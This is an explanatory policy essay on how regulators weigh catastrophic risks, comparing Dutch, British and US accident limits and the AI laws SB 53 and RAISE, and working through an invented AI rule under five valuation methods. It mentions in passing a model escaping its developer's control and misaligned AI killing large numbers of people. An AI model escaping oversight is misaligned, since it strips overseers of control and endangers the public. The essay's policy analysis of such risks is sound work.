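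The Dutch reference values are not hard limits. The province can approve a plant that exceeds them, but it has to explain why. National law no longer requires the calculation. An evaluation found that the graph of deaths against probability did not fit the way officials and citizens see risk, according to LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note from a network of Dutch safety specialists. That mismatch is awkward because, according to TU Delft, public aversion to large death tolls was the reason for the steep limit. Authorities must still consider the chance that ten or more people die, but they can do so by mapping where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors, according to the fact sheet *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020).

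Dutch practice is not consistent either. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defenses give every death the same weight, however many people die at once, although a flood could kill far more people than an accident at a chemical plant.

Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little basis in theory. They cite Evans and Verlander (1997), who showed that whether a site passes a limit of this kind depends only on its worst point. Suppose one plant just reaches the limit for accidents that kill 10 people and is far below it for all larger ones, while another plant just reaches it at every size. Both get the same result, though the second is clearly more dangerous. A cost-benefit analysis with an exponent would at least add up all the risk.

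Britain based its limit on a single political decision. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from ministers' judgment that, after improvements, the risk to people living near the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crowd crush. It also says there are no generally agreed weights for deaths from dreaded causes.

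HSE later moved away from giving larger accidents extra weight. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed that an accident ten times larger need only be ten times rarer. It told inspectors to rely on expected deaths because research had questioned the case for requiring larger accidents to be even rarer. But Britain's test of gross disproportion still favors safety, and the same guidance mentions a suggested upper limit on costs of ten times the benefit for sites close to the intolerable level of risk. Legal advice quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says that judgments about gross disproportion should take into account "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

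In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that people seem to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones that do less harm overall (quoted in Rheinberger and Treich). Yet the safety goals it adopted in 1986 give large accidents no extra weight. They ask that a reactor expose its neighbors to no more than 0.1% of the risk of accidental death that Americans generally face, and no more than 0.1% of their general risk of dying of cancer. These limits are the same no matter how many people a meltdown would kill.

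### What federal guidance says about catastrophe

US agencies follow Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget, when they do cost-benefit analysis. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and, in the same order, directed the budget office to restore the 2003 version.

Under the 2003 version, agencies should use expected values and generally assume that society is neutral about risk, though they may assume otherwise if they explain why. An agency could therefore apply an exponent to the number of deaths in an AI disaster, but most surveys of public attitudes would count against that choice. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, agencies should also provide a formal analysis of the probabilities, which would be the hardest part of an AI rule for them to supply.

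The 2003 version of Circular A-4 does not explicitly discuss catastrophic risks. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) proposes adding such a discussion. At the time, no public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation had tried to value controls on misaligned AI, pandemic mitigation or the prevention of bioterrorism. The paper also notes that the Supreme Court has let agencies treat some small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

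Phillips-Robins agrees with Friedman that choices imply probabilities, so he wants agencies to keep using numbers. But he doesn't trust the numbers alone when a result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, so the agency would then also have to justify the rule in words. An official who thinks people are right to resent being exposed to AI risks without their consent could say so in that justification, without inventing a percentage for it.

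### When no agency proposes a rule

All of this assumes that an agency has started to write a rule. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that getting an agency to start is the main obstacle. The White House reviews the rules that agencies send it but has little say over which ones they write, so cost-benefit analysis can stop a bad rule or improve a weak one but almost never prompts a new one. The law also discourages agencies from acting, because an agency that writes a rule must gather data, take public comments and expect lawsuits, while one that does nothing faces hardly any formal review.

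Livermore gives legal, political and psychological reasons why this problem is worst for catastrophic risks. When he wrote, no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI as the EPA does on pollution, and it was hard to say whose job it would be. Most of the people at risk live abroad or have not been born, so they don't vote. The yearly probability can also be too small to hold anyone's attention. A one-in-a-million yearly risk of an asteroid strike is negligible over a politician's career but adds up to about 5% over 50,000 years.

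His remedy is a regular review, led by the White House regulatory office, that would search for catastrophic risks and for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. The review could lead to new rules, research funding or requests to Congress. There are modest precedents. Under George W. Bush, the office sent agencies a dozen public letters urging them to act, one of which helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under Obama, a review of old rules identified several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars.

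Livermore says measures against catastrophic risks, including those from AI, would pass a cost-benefit test under existing methods. His essay gives no calculation for AI, though Shulman and Thornley's figures support the claim for low-cost measures. If he is right, a dread premium would add benefits to rules that already pass but wouldn't prompt agencies to propose new ones. Livermore observes, however, that agencies respond to politicians, the press and high-profile accidents, so public dread may still get a danger onto the agenda even if the later analysis gives it no weight.

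*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports how 24 American specialists in AI and policy rated 11 kinds of measures in early 2025. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. They put the most hope in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards, and the least in strict measures such as mandatory audits. Extra weight could make the most difference for those strict measures, which are also the expensive ones.

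### The thresholds in AI laws

Some legislatures have acted without waiting for an agency. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it covers include a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state.

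New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

These thresholds give mass deaths some extra weight. SB 53 covers an AI system that might kill 60 people in one incident, but not one that might kill 6,000 people one at a time. Above the threshold, though, a developer has the same duties whether its model might kill 60 people or 60 million. An exponent would instead add more weight the larger the disaster gets.

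The thresholds also imply a dollar value for each death. New York's 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage imply $10 million a death. California's 50 deaths and $1 billion imply $20 million, as if the state had doubled a $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL) for AI disasters. These values are probably a coincidence, especially as both laws count serious injuries along with deaths.

The European Union's AI Act places its most demanding duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act sets no death threshold for these duties. Developers must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

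Cost-benefit analysis probably didn't shape any of these provisions. Like Congress, the legislatures in California and New York could pass their laws without it. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, but negotiators added the systemic-risk duties later. The lack of analysis may not matter much, because publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents cost little compared with the harms at stake, and extra weight for dread matters when a rule costs billions.

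### An invented rule, counted five ways

As an invented example, suppose a US agency proposes an AI rule that would cost $8 billion a year and halve a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills a million Americans. Cutting the chance by 1 in 2,000 would prevent an average of 500 deaths a year. The rule would cost each American about $24 a year and lower each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 680,000, which is worth about $15 if the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

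To apply an exponent, the agency can use a method that Bohnenblust and Slovic proposed in 1998, which Rheinberger and Treich describe. It multiplies the weighted number of deaths by the VSL. One death raised to any power is still one, so the weighted number shows how many separate deaths the disaster is equivalent to. With an exponent of 1.1, a milder aversion than in the earlier examples, the sum is

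0.0005 × 1,000,000^1.1 ≈ 0.0005 × 3.98 million ≈ 1,990 deaths

With an exponent of 0.84, which Rheinberger estimated from people's choices about road safety, it is about 55. If the rule spared 30 million people ten anxious days each, the agency could also count that anxiety at $13 a day, the FDA's figure for a day of worry about a torn glove.

| How the agency counts | Calculation | Benefit per year | Verdict at a cost of $8 billion |
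|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm only | 500 × $10 million | $5 billion | Reject |
| Doubled VSL for dread | 500 × $20 million | $10 billion | Accept |
| Exponent of 1.1 | 1,990 × $10 million | $20 billion | Accept |
| Exponent of 0.84 | 55 × $10 million | $0.55 billion | Reject |
| Expected harm plus anxiety | $5 billion + 30 million × 10 × $13 | $8.9 billion | Accept |

Fairly small changes to the analysis would be enough for the rule to pass. A dread premium of 60% would do it, as would an exponent of about 1.03 or eight anxious days per person instead of ten. An agency that wanted to approve the rule could easily find a defensible-looking reason, and one that wanted to reject it could cite surveys that support an exponent below 1. The agency should therefore choose its method before it sees the result.

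It should also count the ordinary costs of a disaster before adding any weight. By the estimate that Shulman and Thornley use, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, deaths included. If an AI disaster that killed a million Americans did as much damage in total, halving its chance would be worth

0.0005 × $16 trillion = $8 billion

and the rule would break even without any allowance for dread or catastrophe aversion.

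A British-style test would require the rule, because a cost of 1.6 times the expected benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. Under the Trump administration's demand that agencies offset the costs of new rules, the agency would first have to find $8 billion of savings in other rules, however much weight it gave the benefits.

Limits on large accidents set how much danger is acceptable, not whether a particular rule is worthwhile. Extending HSE's criterion in a straight line from 50 deaths to a million allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million. The Dutch formula allows 1 in a million billion. The chance that remains after the rule, 1 in 2,000, is 50,000 times the first figure and 500 billion times the second. Taken literally, either limit would require officials to stop the activity. But nobody designed these limits for a disaster of this size, and extending them that far can give implausible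 results. Using the Dutch exponent of 2 to value the rule puts its benefit at $5 quadrillion a year, about 170 times the country's GDP.

### Changing the probability

The 1-in-1,000 chance is an assumption, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table repeats the calculation with starting chances ten times lower and ten times higher, still assuming that the rule halves the chance. The benefit from relieving anxiety stays at $3.9 billion because it depends on how dangerous people think AI is.

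| How the agency counts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm only | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Doubled VSL for dread | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Exponent of 1.1 | $2 billion | $20 billion | $199 billion |
| Exponent of 0.84 | $0.05 billion | $0.55 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Expected harm plus anxiety | $4.4 billion | $8.9 billion | $53.9 billion |

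If the starting chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the rule fails the cost-benefit test under every method, and if it is 1 in 100, the rule passes under every method except the one with an exponent of 0.84. Doubling the value of a statistical life (VSL) changes the result only if the starting chance is between 0.8 and 1.6 in 1,000, and counting anxiety changes it in almost the same range.

Expert estimates differ by far more than that. One panel's estimate of a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow, implies a risk of roughly 1 in 3,700 a year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade implies at least 1 in 100 a year. Both concern disasters much larger than a million deaths, but an agency that relied on the panel's estimate would reject the invented rule under all five methods, while one that relied on Hubinger's would accept it under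 four. The choice of expert would therefore affect the result more than the decision to count dread.

The share of the risk that the rule removes matters as much as the starting chance, because the agency multiplies the two. If testing and security removed 5% of the risk instead of half, the benefit at a starting chance of 1 in 1,000 would be $0.5 billion, the same as removing half the risk at a starting chance of 1 in 10,000. The share is probably easier to study, because researchers can at least test whether a safeguard stops a theft or a dangerous request.

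The exponent has the second-largest effect, after the probability. Raising it from 0.84 to 1.1 increases the benefit 36-fold, which is less than the hundredfold range in the probability table but far more than the effect of doubling the VSL. The effect of the same change grows with the size of the disaster, from 11-fold for 10,000 deaths to nearly 400-fold for the death of everyone alive. For extinction, it could therefore outweigh a tenfold error in the probability in either direction. An agency can avoid most of this problem by counting knock-on harms instead of using an exponent, but it needs a probability under all five methods.
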